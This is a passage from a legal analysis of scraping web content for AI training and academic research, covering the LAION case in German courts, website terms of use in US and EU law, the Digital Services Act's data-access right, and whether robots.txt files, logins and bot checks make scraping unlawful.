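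The Regional Court had suspected that LAION already possessed suitable technology in 2021, because its software could interpret captions. This reasoning seems weak, because software that can match "dog on a beach" to a photograph may be unable to detect that a paragraph of legal terms forbids downloading it. LAION's program also worked from a list of image addresses, and nothing in the process the courts describe would have taken it to the page with the ban.

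The Higher Regional Court's approach to proof is easier to criticise. According to CMS, the party relying on the exception must prove that there was no valid opt-out, but the rightholder must first explain what the opt-out looked like and, where necessary, why a machine could read it. Kneschke therefore had to explain what text-processing software could do in 2021, although LAION, an association of machine-learning researchers, knew much more about this. In the Regional Court, he had pointed only to services available in 2023.

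Courts have also been more lenient towards rightholders. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* discusses an earlier case, not involving AI training, in which the court effectively treated a policy as machine-readable because the public could read it online. That standard is simple, but it makes "machine-readable" almost meaningless.

The appeal ruling on plain language may not protect scrapers who download works later. The court considered what software could do when LAION downloaded the photograph, so the same sentence could be a valid opt-out against a download in 2026.

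### The "data laundering" objection

Critics accuse nonprofits like LAION of "data laundering." A company training a commercial image generator can't use the research exception, but a nonprofit can use it to copy billions of images without letting photographers opt out, then publish a dataset for the company to train on.

Kneschke raised this objection in court and offered some evidence. The published LG Hamburg judgment omits the companies' names. LAION admitted that one company had given it computing resources while it was being set up, but said another body had done the same. It denied receiving money from the company. Kneschke cited an interview in which the company's founder and chief executive reportedly said it had financed the dataset.

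A co-founder of LAION was also the company's head of machine-learning operations, and another LAION member was a research scientist there. LAION replied that both were unpaid volunteers for the association and had to earn a living somewhere.

The most awkward evidence LAION faced was an online chat from September 2021. According to Kneschke, a co-founder of LAION urged colleagues to finish an earlier, smaller dataset quickly because an employee of a commercial AI developer, or the developer itself, had given $5,000. He allegedly said they should give this backer the data even if they couldn't release it publicly yet. LAION didn't dispute the chat itself.

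The Regional Court found this evidence insufficient because Kneschke had to prove that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results. Two members' jobs didn't prove decisive influence. The court didn't decide whether a promise of early access could count as preferential access, because there was no evidence that the company that provided the $5,000 controlled LAION. It also considered commercial use of the finished dataset irrelevant, because research by companies is still research, even though the exception doesn't protect such research.

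The Higher Regional Court agreed that no company had decisive influence. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a Federal Court of Justice press release, adds that the appeal judges saw commercial use as inherent in LAION's open-source approach, which makes the dataset available to everyone, including companies.

The rulings follow the wording of the exclusion, but that wording leaves gaps. A nonprofit might depend entirely on donated computing even though the donor lacks the structural control described in the directive's recitals. And because the exclusion requires both control and preferential access, a company that did control a nonprofit could in principle avoid it by having the dataset released to everyone on the same day. The nonprofit would still have to meet the rest of the definition of a research organisation, which judges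 could use to stop an obvious sham.

"Laundering" only partly describes a dataset of links, because LAION's table doesn't include copies of the photographs. A company that trains on it has to download the images itself. If it does so in Germany, it needs its own legal ground, normally the general text and data mining exception, which lets rightsholders opt out.

The company receives a list of 5.85 billion pairs from which LAION has already removed the poor matches. Making that list took a great deal of copying and checking, which the company couldn't have done itself under the research exception. If it then trains a model in a country where EU opt-outs don't apply, a German photographer may never have a chance to refuse. The courts could reasonably say that this was not LAION's infringement, but that doesn't answer the photographer's complaint.

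### What the Federal Court of Justice could change

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, and Preiss (2025), in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*, reported that Kneschke had confirmed he was appealing. The Federal Court of Justice heard the appeal on 3 September 2026 without giving a decision. Koch explained that the relevant German copyright law implements an EU directive, so his court must refer any open question about the directive's meaning to the CJEU.

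Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the German judges were "poised" to refer the case, with questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exemption. The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026).

A referral to the CJEU would probably delay the outcome for a long time. In *Like Company v. Google*, the CJEU was still deliberating 20 months after the referral. Once the CJEU answered, the case would go back to the German judges for a final ruling. Until then, researchers could still cite the Hamburg judgments in their support, but the law would not be settled.

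The definition of mining matters most to universities because both exceptions depend on it. If checking an image against its caption were not mining, LAION would lose under both Article 3 and Article 4. A university that downloaded posts to remove mislabelled or irrelevant ones might then have to show that this cleaning was part of a larger analysis. The example team could probably show this, since it cleans the posts to train its own classifier. A lab that prepares datasets only for others would find that harder.

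A stricter reading of "scientific research" or "research organisation" would mainly hurt independent nonprofits. The example team's German university clearly qualifies as an institution, and it plans to study the posts itself. LAION, by contrast, would have to show that it did its own research, a factual question the Regional Court thought it did not need to answer.

A ruling on opt-outs would affect companies and others who rely on Article 4. If the judges decided that an opt-out written in plain language already counted as machine-readable in 2021, many old commercial datasets could contain works whose owners had validly opted out. LAION could still win under the research exception.

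Kneschke has asked only for an injunction over one photograph. If he won, LAION would have to stop copying that photograph for AI training datasets, but other photographers could use the court's reasoning to bring similar claims. The judges don't need to rule on whether training a model is lawful. Koch stressed at the hearing that the case concerned the creation of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained AI on it.

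## Do a website's terms of use bind researchers who scrape it?

Robert Kneschke relied on the picture agency's ban on bots only in his copyright argument. A website can also enforce such a ban as a contract, and fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Researchers may therefore owe the site damages even if copyright law permits their copying.

In the United States, a website's terms bind a research team only if the team agreed to them, and some judges think copyright law overrides a ban on scraping even if it did. In the EU, a university that relies on the Article 3 exception can ignore a ban on mining, but a company usually can't.

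### How a scraper agrees to the terms

Opening an account is the clearest way to agree to a website's terms. A new user clicks a button marked "I agree", and US courts routinely enforce these "clickwrap" contracts against people who never read them. If a doctoral student registers on the example forum and scrapes it while logged in, she has almost certainly broken a contract. Her click may not bind her university, because she may lack authority to sign contracts for it, but the forum could still sue her personally.

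Many sites also claim that people accept the terms just by browsing, an arrangement lawyers call "browsewrap". In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited when such terms bind visitors. A visitor who doesn't actually know the terms is bound only if the site displays them conspicuously and the visitor clearly shows agreement through an action such as ticking a box.

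Judge William Alsup applied this rule in X's lawsuit against the scraping company Bright Data. In his May 2024 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said the rule should protect many people from X's terms but didn't protect Bright Data, a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept scraping.

If a research team's ethics application mentions that a forum's terms forbid scraping, the team has actual knowledge of the ban, and a judge could find that it accepted the ban by scraping anyway. Not reading the terms offers little protection, because the forum's operator can email the team about the ban.

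### Scraping while logged out

Knowing the terms matters only if they cover what the scraper does. Bright Data once had Facebook and Instagram accounts, which it said it used for advertising. In November 2022, Meta told it to stop scraping within 48 hours. Five days later, Bright Data replied that it had closed its accounts and rejected Meta's terms, and it kept collecting pages that anyone could see without logging in.

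Meta sued Bright Data for breach of contract. Meta's terms banned collecting data by "automated means", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, and Meta argued that the ban applied whether or not the scraper had logged in. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Meta and found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

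*Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (McCarthy, 2024) explains the rest of Chen's reasoning. Chen read Meta's terms as applying to account holders. The 2009 version had covered anyone who accessed Facebook, "whether or not you are a registered member", but Meta had since removed that wording. Chen also found that Bright Data's logged-out scraping was unrelated to its accounts, even while it had them. Meta cited a clause that kept the scraping ban in force after an account was closed, but Chen wouldn't enforce it because it had no time limit and courts are reluctant to read a contract as a lifelong promise.

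McCarthy called the decision an earthquake because scrapers who knew about a ban and ignored it had historically lost, whether or not they were logged in. He expected an appeal, but according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Meta dropped its remaining claim the next month and waived its right to appeal.

The ruling protects researchers less than it first appears to, because it depended heavily on the wording of Meta's terms. X's terms claim to bind anyone who views the site, and four months later Alsup held that they bound Bright Data even if it had closed its X account. A website with terms like Meta's can adopt X's broader claim by adding a sentence.

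If the example forum's terms mention only registered users, a team that scrapes without logging in has a good argument that it never agreed to them. A researcher's private account probably doesn't spoil that argument if she uses it only to chat about gardening, but it would be simpler to have a colleague without an account do the scraping.

### When copyright law overrides the terms

Alsup found that Bright Data had a contract with X, but X's contract claim still failed. Under California law, a party can't sue over a breach that causes no damage, and X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed its servers. The rest of the claim failed because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims.

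X's September 2023 terms prohibited scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. They also prohibited copying, distributing or selling posts except through the channels X provided. But users owned the posts, and X had only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup thought X was using its terms to exercise a copyright owner's power over other people's work.

He found that this conflicted with the Copyright Act in several ways. It interfered with posters' rights, because X could stop people from copying a picture even if the photographer who shared it was happy for them to do so. It also left no room for fair use, because people would need X's permission, and would usually have to pay, for copying that the Act lets them do for free. And it restricted material that Congress left free for everyone, such as likes and user names.

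X imposes the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, so in practice they work much like legislation. Alsup said that his concern did not extend to a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

X filed a more detailed complaint, and in November 2024 the Northern District of California let it pursue its claims about access to its systems but again rejected its claims about copying and selling data. X now alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic but 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, caused intermittent server failures, and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. Judge Alsup considered these allegations enough for the case to continue, though X still had to prove them. He also accepted that a scraper could be acting deceptively if it used fake accounts or constantly changing internet addresses to get around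 X's limits.

Bright Data had meanwhile brought antitrust counterclaims, most of which survived X's attempt to have them dismissed, according to Law360's *X Loses Bid To Toss Data Scraper's Antitrust Counterclaims*. Eslinger (2025), in *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*, reported that the companies had reached a settlement in principle and that the judge had paused the case. An appeals court was therefore unlikely to review Alsup's view of preemption.

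His reasoning fits the example team's situation closely. The forum's users own their posts, the team has a good fair use argument, and 100,000 page requests spread over a few weeks wouldn't strain an ordinary server.

### Rulings that favour the website

Other judges have been more willing to let a platform rely on its terms. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping Reddit posts to train its Claude models. Reddit brought five claims under California law, including breach of contract, and none for copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute.

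On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same court as Alsup and Chen, sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she held that every claim contained "an extra element" that distinguished it from copyright infringement. The extra element was the user agreement's restriction on scraping for commercial use in the contract claim, and the privacy Reddit had promised its users in the claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's contracts with them.

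Thompson and Alsup applied different tests. Thompson asked whether Reddit's rights were equivalent to copyright, which is the test in section 301 of the Copyright Act. Alsup thought that a contractual right could differ from copyright and still interfere with it, so he asked whether enforcing X's terms would undermine the Act. Alsup's test seems better for standard terms on a public website, because almost any contract claim can pass Thompson's. A contract claim requires a promise, which copyright infringement doesn't.

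The Reddit order settles only which court hears the case, not who wins, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and any doubt counted against it. Thompson wrote that Reddit's agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic raised preemption again before a San Francisco judge in August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

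The federal appeals courts also disagree. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced a licence that came with a telephone directory on CD-ROM, even though it assumed that nobody held copyright in the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2022, in a case the lyrics website Genius had brought against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that copyright law preempted its contract claim.

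A platform can influence which of these views applies by choosing where disputes are heard. Since November 2024, X's terms have sent most disputes to courts in Texas, where the federal appeals court held in 1990 that a contractual promise can count as an extra element. If X sued a researcher today, the researcher could cite Alsup's ruling, but a Texas court might not follow it.

### Is it a crime to break the terms?

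Breaking a website's terms is not in itself a computer crime in the United States, although this was uncertain for years. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If every breach of a site's terms counted as either, someone who lied about their age on a dating site could be prosecuted.

The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to know whether this law threatened their work. To test whether job websites discriminated by race or sex, they planned to create fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. John Bates, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a public website's terms would not violate the Act.

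The next year the Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad reason. It said the government's interpretation would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It left open whether a contract alone could put part of a computer off limits.

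For public pages, the Ninth Circuit mostly removed that uncertainty in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave. The court found that the Act probably doesn't apply to pages that are open to anyone with a web browser, even after the owner tells a scraper to stop. (Logins and other technical barriers can change the answer.)

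hiQ still lost the case. Later in 2022 Chen held that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who created fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. The computer-crime law asks whether the site was open, and LinkedIn's public profiles were. Contract law asks what hiQ had promised, and it had accepted an agreement that forbade scraping. A researcher who cites hiQ as proof that scraping public pages is legal has only told half the story.

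### Contracts in the EU

In the EU, Article 7 of Directive 2019/790 overrides contract terms that contradict the research exception in Article 3. The forum therefore can't enforce its ban on scraping against copying that Article 3 permits, even if someone at the German university clicked "I agree".

The directive gives no such protection to people who rely on Article 4. A startup may therefore comply with copyright law and still break a contract. Suppose it registers on the forum to scrape it, and the terms contain a ban that a court considers not machine-readable. The ban fails as an opt-out, so the copying doesn't infringe copyright, but the forum can still sue for breach of contract.

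The protection for universities has gaps too. Germany's version, section 60g of its Copyright Act, prevents a "rightholder" from relying on a restrictive contract. A forum that owns neither the posts nor a database right might argue that it isn't a rightholder and so can still enforce its terms. That argument should fail, because Article 7 isn't limited to rightholders and German courts have to interpret national law in line with the directive where they can. The outcome is less clear if the terms choose Californian law and the forum sues there, since an American judge has no obligation to apply Article 7.

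A website's terms may restrict scraping even when no intellectual property right protects the data. Ryanair required visitors to its website to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes, and PR Aviation ticked it before scraping flight data. The Database Directive didn't stop Ryanair from relying on those terms, because the directive's safeguards for users cover only protected databases.

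The same logic could weaken Article 7. Article 3 is an exception to copyright and the database right. If neither right covers a table of flight prices or follower counts, a website might argue that the exception does not apply to the table, so a ban on scraping it does not contradict Article 3. A court could avoid that result by reading Article 7 in light of its purpose, since it would be perverse if researchers had more freedom to mine a novel than a timetable. Still, no decision appears to rule the argument out.

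Judge Alsup reached nearly the opposite result in California. X argued that copyright law couldn't displace its contract claims over follower lists because such lists usually lack the originality copyright requires. He replied that Congress deliberately left such facts free to use under the Copyright Act, and that a company can't restrict their use through standard terms.

### Which clauses still matter

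A website's terms of use contain many rules besides a ban on scraping, and a research team that can ignore the ban may still have to follow the others.

| Clause | US team, logged out | German university under Article 3 | Startup under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scraping of public pages | Uncertain, because courts disagree about preemption | Unenforceable | Enforceable if the startup agreed |
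| Limits on server load | Enforceable, especially if the site can show harm | Enforceable if proportionate | Enforceable |
| No fake accounts | Enforceable against whoever opens one | Probably enforceable | Enforceable |
| No republishing of posts | Possibly preempted, but posters can sue | Enforceable | Enforceable |

A US forum might be unable to enforce its ban on republishing posts, because Alsup's ruling covered selling data as well as scraping it. That wouldn't give the team a right to publish the posts, because the people who wrote them still own the copyright. In the EU, the Article 3 exception doesn't permit publication, so a term forbidding it doesn't conflict with the exception.

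Fake accounts are risky almost everywhere. Opening one requires clicking to accept the terms and making a false statement, and doing so can greatly strengthen a site's claims about deception. The researchers in *Sandvig* needed fictitious profiles to measure discrimination. But the ruling only concerned criminal liability, so the job sites could still have sued them for breach of contract.

Promises about users' privacy may also survive preemption. Alsup said a platform could in principle bring claims that really protected its users, though he didn't believe X was doing so. Thompson allowed Reddit's interference claim to proceed on that basis. A team that removes posts from its dataset after users delete them gives a platform much weaker grounds for such a claim.

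### What X and Reddit forbid, and whom they have sued

X bans scraping, and under the terms it introduced in November 2024, anyone who breaks them by viewing or accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million. A project that took three million posts in a day would owe $45,000, while one that took 100,000 in total would owe nothing under this clause. The fixed sum means that X does not have to prove a loss, which was one of the problems with its first complaint against Bright Data. Courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm.

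Researchers who use X's official API are also subject to its developer agreement, which since June 2025 has prohibited using X's content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". This ban does not seem to cover a small classifier built from scratch, but a team that fine-tunes a general language model to sort posts, as many now do, would be much closer to breaking it.

Reddit's user agreement lets bots crawl the site within the limits of its robots.txt file but forbids scraping without Reddit's "prior written consent". Its API terms forbid training machine-learning models on posts without permission from the posts' authors. This condition is odd for academic research because Reddit's users are mostly pseudonymous and a dataset may contain posts by tens of thousands of them. Academics can apply for data through a separate programme, Reddit for Researchers.

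Both companies have gone to court. Besides its case against Bright Data, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped X for reports on hate speech. X blamed the reports for lost advertising. According to National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access*, a judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. X appealed.

In October 2025, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and several scraping businesses, including SerpApi, for obtaining Reddit posts from Google's search results. The case is mainly about technical barriers, and a Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss it in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit.

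None of these defendants is a university. Most academics are more likely to have a server blocked or an account closed than to be sued. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. But one defendant, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a nonprofit publishing research, so researchers without a commercial motive can still be sued.

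### Why platforms set limits, and what researchers lose

Platforms have some reasonable grounds to restrict scrapers. McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng (2025) scrape YouTube for their own studies, but they accept in *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* that platforms may feel responsible for their users' work and personal data. A family may post a birthday video on YouTube for a few relatives without expecting it to be used to train a video model. Platforms also dislike paying for the bandwidth that AI developers use to download millions of videos.

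Platforms also want to earn money from the data, and sometimes this appears to be their main concern. Judge Alsup noted that X was "happy to allow" copying "so long as it gets paid". Licensing income is a legitimate business interest, but it is hard to reconcile with a privacy argument, because users have no more privacy when X sells their posts than when a university scrapes them.

Measures aimed at AI companies can also stop researchers. McGrady and his colleagues sample YouTube videos at random to estimate what the site contains, and they put the total at about 15 billion videos. Official APIs rarely support random sampling, so they scraped the site with a tool that AI developers also use. YouTube then blocked the computers they relied on at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A Google insider had warned them months earlier that a crackdown was coming because of AI companies.

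Official access isn't always an adequate substitute for scraping. McGrady and colleagues describe permissions that limit daily requests or require researchers to delete raw data or submit papers to the platform before publication. The data can also be unreliable. Studies using TikTok's research API suggested that users posted well over half of all TikTok videos on Saturdays, which is hard to believe. TikTok's staff told the team that the API covers only a subset of the platform.

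They also report that hostility from X and Reddit has forced many colleagues to halt projects completely, but they have a stake in the matter and don't give a number. Reuters reported that a 2023 survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research found 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones after Twitter changed its data access. Members of a group that campaigns for access may be more likely than others to have had trouble, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of all research has stopped. But it is fairly good evidence that the restrictions have ended some studies.

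### A right to platform data under the Digital Services Act

The EU has responded by giving some researchers a legal right to platform data. Article 40(12) of its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services. This includes real-time data where technically possible.

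Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They don't need a university post, and nonprofit groups can qualify. They must also show that they need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

The European Commission enforced this right against X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million for this and other breaches of the Act. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles for them. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. If the decision stands, a very large platform can't comply with Article 40(12) by offering an official API and banning other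 ways of collecting data.

The example team might not benefit from the Digital Services Act. Its forum would have to be enormous to count as a very large platform, and a general study of how people argue doesn't obviously concern a systemic risk. The German researchers would have a much stronger case if they studied how false claims about voting persuade people on X. They would still need Article 3 to copy the posts, since the Act gives them access to the data but no copyright licence.

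## When do robots.txt files, logins and paywalls make scraping unlawful?

Few research projects qualify for a legal right to platform data, so most researchers depend on what websites leave open. Scraping past a login or paywall without permission is usually unlawful in both the United States and the EU. Ignoring a robots.txt file is usually lawful, at least for university researchers. The law is less clear about checks that let people in but keep programs out, and US courts disagreed about them in 2026.

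### Requests and locks

A robots.txt file is a short text file listing the pages that a website wants crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to leave alone. The example forum might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/rules/
```

The asterisk means the instructions apply to every crawler. The second line is a request to stay out of the members' pages, and the third makes an exception for the forum rules.

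A server will still send the pages that a robots.txt file disallows to a crawler that ignores the file. With a login, the server withholds the page until the visitor enters a password, and with a paywall the visitor also has to pay. Rate limits and bot checks are harder to classify. A rate limit delays or refuses visitors who request too many pages, while a bot check is meant to tell programs from people.

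| Barrier | Getting past it in the US | Getting past it in the EU, for a university |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Generally no breach of the circumvention law | Generally allowed under the Article 3 exception |
| Rate limit | Unsettled | Risky if the limit is proportionate |
| Bot check | Possibly unlawful, because courts disagree | Probably defeats lawful access |
| Login or paywall | Usually unlawful | Defeats lawful access |

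### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Federal judge Sidney Stein (2025) explained in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that, under the statute, a measure does this if visitors normally have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

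A password is information of this kind, so logins and paywalls normally qualify. A researcher who signs in with her own account hasn't circumvented anything, though she may still be breaking the forum's terms.

Fair use may not help a team that breaks section 1201. As Howard-Sukhil explains, liability for circumvention is separate from liability for infringement, and courts generally apply section 1201's ban on circumvention even when the copying would be lawful. The Second Circuit rejected a fair use defence in 2001. In 2004 the Federal Circuit read the ban more narrowly, as covering only access reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. A team that relied on the Federal Circuit's reading would take a considerable risk in New York.

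Section 1201 also removes two practical protections that researchers have against copyright claims. A forum with a non-exclusive licence generally can't sue for infringement of its users' posts, but anyone injured by circumvention can sue under the DMCA. Owners who registered their copyright too late can't get statutory damages for infringement, but that rule doesn't apply to circumvention. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, statutory damages for circumvention range from $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted every page request as a separate act, scraping 100,000 posts with one request each could lead to damages of $20 million to $250 million.

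A court must waive the damages if a nonprofit university proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. This would be hard to prove if the team's notes discuss how to deal with the forum's bot check.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can also apply when data is behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke this law by continuing to collect data from behind Facebook's login after Facebook told it to stop. Facebook members had let the company use their accounts, but their permission wasn't enough. A researcher whose account a forum has closed could therefore break the same law by continuing to scrape through a colleague's account.

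### Why robots.txt is not an access control

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of circumventing its robots.txt files by scraping pages that the files marked as off-limits to OpenAI's crawler. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can reach the page simply by disregarding the request, which isn't circumvention.

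Judge Stein refused to let Ziff Davis amend its complaint because the amendment would have been futile, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025).

A Pennsylvania court did treat robots.txt as an access control in 2007, but in unusual circumstances. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages, blocked visitors from seeing an archived page if the site's robots.txt file excluded it, so the Archive's software enforced what the file only requested. The court warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general, and Stein distinguished the case for this reason.

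Stein's ruling does not bind other courts, but his reading fits the statute well. It helps the example team only against a section 1201 claim, not against a claim for breach of the forum's terms.

### Is a bot check an access control?

Two federal courts considered SearchGuard, Google's bot check, in July 2026. Google introduced it in January 2025 to block programs that scrape its search results. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a test that an ordinary browser completes without the user noticing. Google sued SerpApi, which sells data from Google's search results, for circumventing it.

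Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed Google's claims on 20 July. PPC Land reports that she found many search results contain no copyrighted work, so section 1201 does not cover a barrier in front of them. Some results include licensed pictures, but Google hadn't shown that their owners had authorised SearchGuard. She did accept that Google had adequately alleged circumvention.

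Google amended its complaint and lost again in November. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. The judge gave Google until 30 November to try again.

Reddit did better in its own case against SerpApi and Perplexity, where a New York court on 31 July let most of its DMCA claims over SearchGuard proceed. SerpApi argued that a measure can't control access to a page that anyone can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court replied that SearchGuard works like a door that recognises a house's residents and stays shut for everyone else.

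The comparison is a bit strained, because people who want to scrape a public forum are free to read it themselves and only their software is blocked. But under the statute, the test is whether a visitor has to go through a process to gain access, and a bot check imposes one. On the wording alone, Reddit seems to have the better argument.

The example forum resembles Reddit more than Google. Nearly all its pages contain a copyrighted post, so the first weakness in Google's case would rarely arise. Whether the second arises depends on what users agreed to. The New York court thought that Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google plausibly gave Google the necessary authority. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that companies with clearly documented rights and restrictions will be better placed to bring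 such claims, so a forum might improve its position by rewriting its terms.

Both courts were deciding whether the complaints could go ahead, and neither has ruled on the evidence. In the meantime, an academic team that meets a bot check should assume that getting past it could be circumvention, and ask the site for access.

Whether exceeding a site's rate limit makes scraping unlawful has received less attention. A team can avoid the question by staying within the limit. At 30 pages a minute, for example, downloading 100,000 posts, one per page, takes less than two and a half days.

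#### Videos that anyone can watch

Researchers who collect videos face a related dispute. Anyone can watch a public YouTube video, but YouTube hinders downloading with an encryption system called a rolling cipher. The dispute is over whether the cipher controls access or only copying. This matters because, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains, the DMCA bans supplying tools to defeat either kind of control but bans using them only against access controls.

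According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a federal court in California held in 2017 that section 1201 should not cover technology that lets people view a work and restricts only copying. Recent decisions have been less favourable to downloaders. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, another California court allowed a claim over YouTube's system to proceed even though the videos were public. In *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, McCarthy (2026) complains that the DMCA is displacing copyright law for public content.

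In August 2026 a Massachusetts judge let record companies add a similar claim to their lawsuit against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces the order, including Suno's objection that the cipher inhibits copying but not access. Downloading YouTube videos therefore carries a risk for a lab that scraping an open text forum doesn't.

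### The exemption for university text and data mining

Every three years the Library of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. It created an exemption for text and data mining in 2021, then renewed and expanded it in October 2024. Howard-Sukhil sets out what it covers:

- Films on DVD or Blu-ray, or sold as digital downloads.
- Texts distributed electronically, such as ebooks. Computer programs are excluded, and so are collections that someone compiled specifically for mining, so a university can't use the exemption to unlock a commercial mining dataset.

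The researchers must be affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education. The institution must own a lawfully acquired copy or hold a licence with no time limit. It must also store the works securely, using either measures agreed with the copyright owners or those it applies to its own highly confidential information.

The 2024 revision made it easier to use an existing collection for a new project, which matters because collections take a long time to build. One scholar told Howard-Sukhil that buying, unlocking and cleaning tens of thousands of ebooks had taken about a thousand hours. The Copyright Office also confirmed that researchers may annotate the works.

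The exemption is of little use for web posts. A post is a text distributed electronically, but a university doesn't own a copy of a page on somebody else's server. If the forum requires a login, members only have permission to read, which the forum can withdraw. The exemption is of little use for a newspaper subscription that expires after a year, too, because the access is temporary.

Where the exemption applies, it lifts only the ban on the act of circumvention. A lab can still face claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The separate ban on supplying circumvention tools also remains in force, so a lab that publishes its code with its paper could violate it.

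The current exemptions run until October 2027. Petitioners applied for them in 2023, so applications for the next round would fall in 2026 on the same timetable. Renewing the current exemptions unchanged would not help people who study forums. They would need an exemption for material that their university can lawfully access but doesn't own, and copyright owners would probably oppose it.

### How barriers affect the EU exceptions

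In Advocate General Szpunar's view, access gained by circumventing technical protection is not lawful access under EU law. The German half of the example team could therefore lose the Article 3 exception if it bypassed a login. A robots.txt file does not have this effect on research under Article 3, because it does not block access to the page.

Article 3(3) lets rightholders secure their networks and databases, but it does not cover protecting their income from data licences. A forum that blocks every automated request, however slow, because it would rather sell its archive goes further than security requires. Under the directive's recitals, security measures also should not undermine the exception.

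This doesn't entitle researchers to get past an excessive block on their own initiative. EU law requires member states to ensure that people entitled to use the exception can get the means to do so, such as an unblocked connection or a copy of the files. Section 95b of the German Copyright Act lets them claim those means from the rightholder. The university would have to ask the forum and sue if it refused, which could easily take longer than the research grant lasts. The forum might also reply that it isn't a rightholder.

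As written, the EU rules are more permissive than the US exemption because they don't require the university to own a copy. In the short term, though, a doctoral student who encounters a CAPTCHA is in much the same position under either.

### How many sites restrict crawlers?

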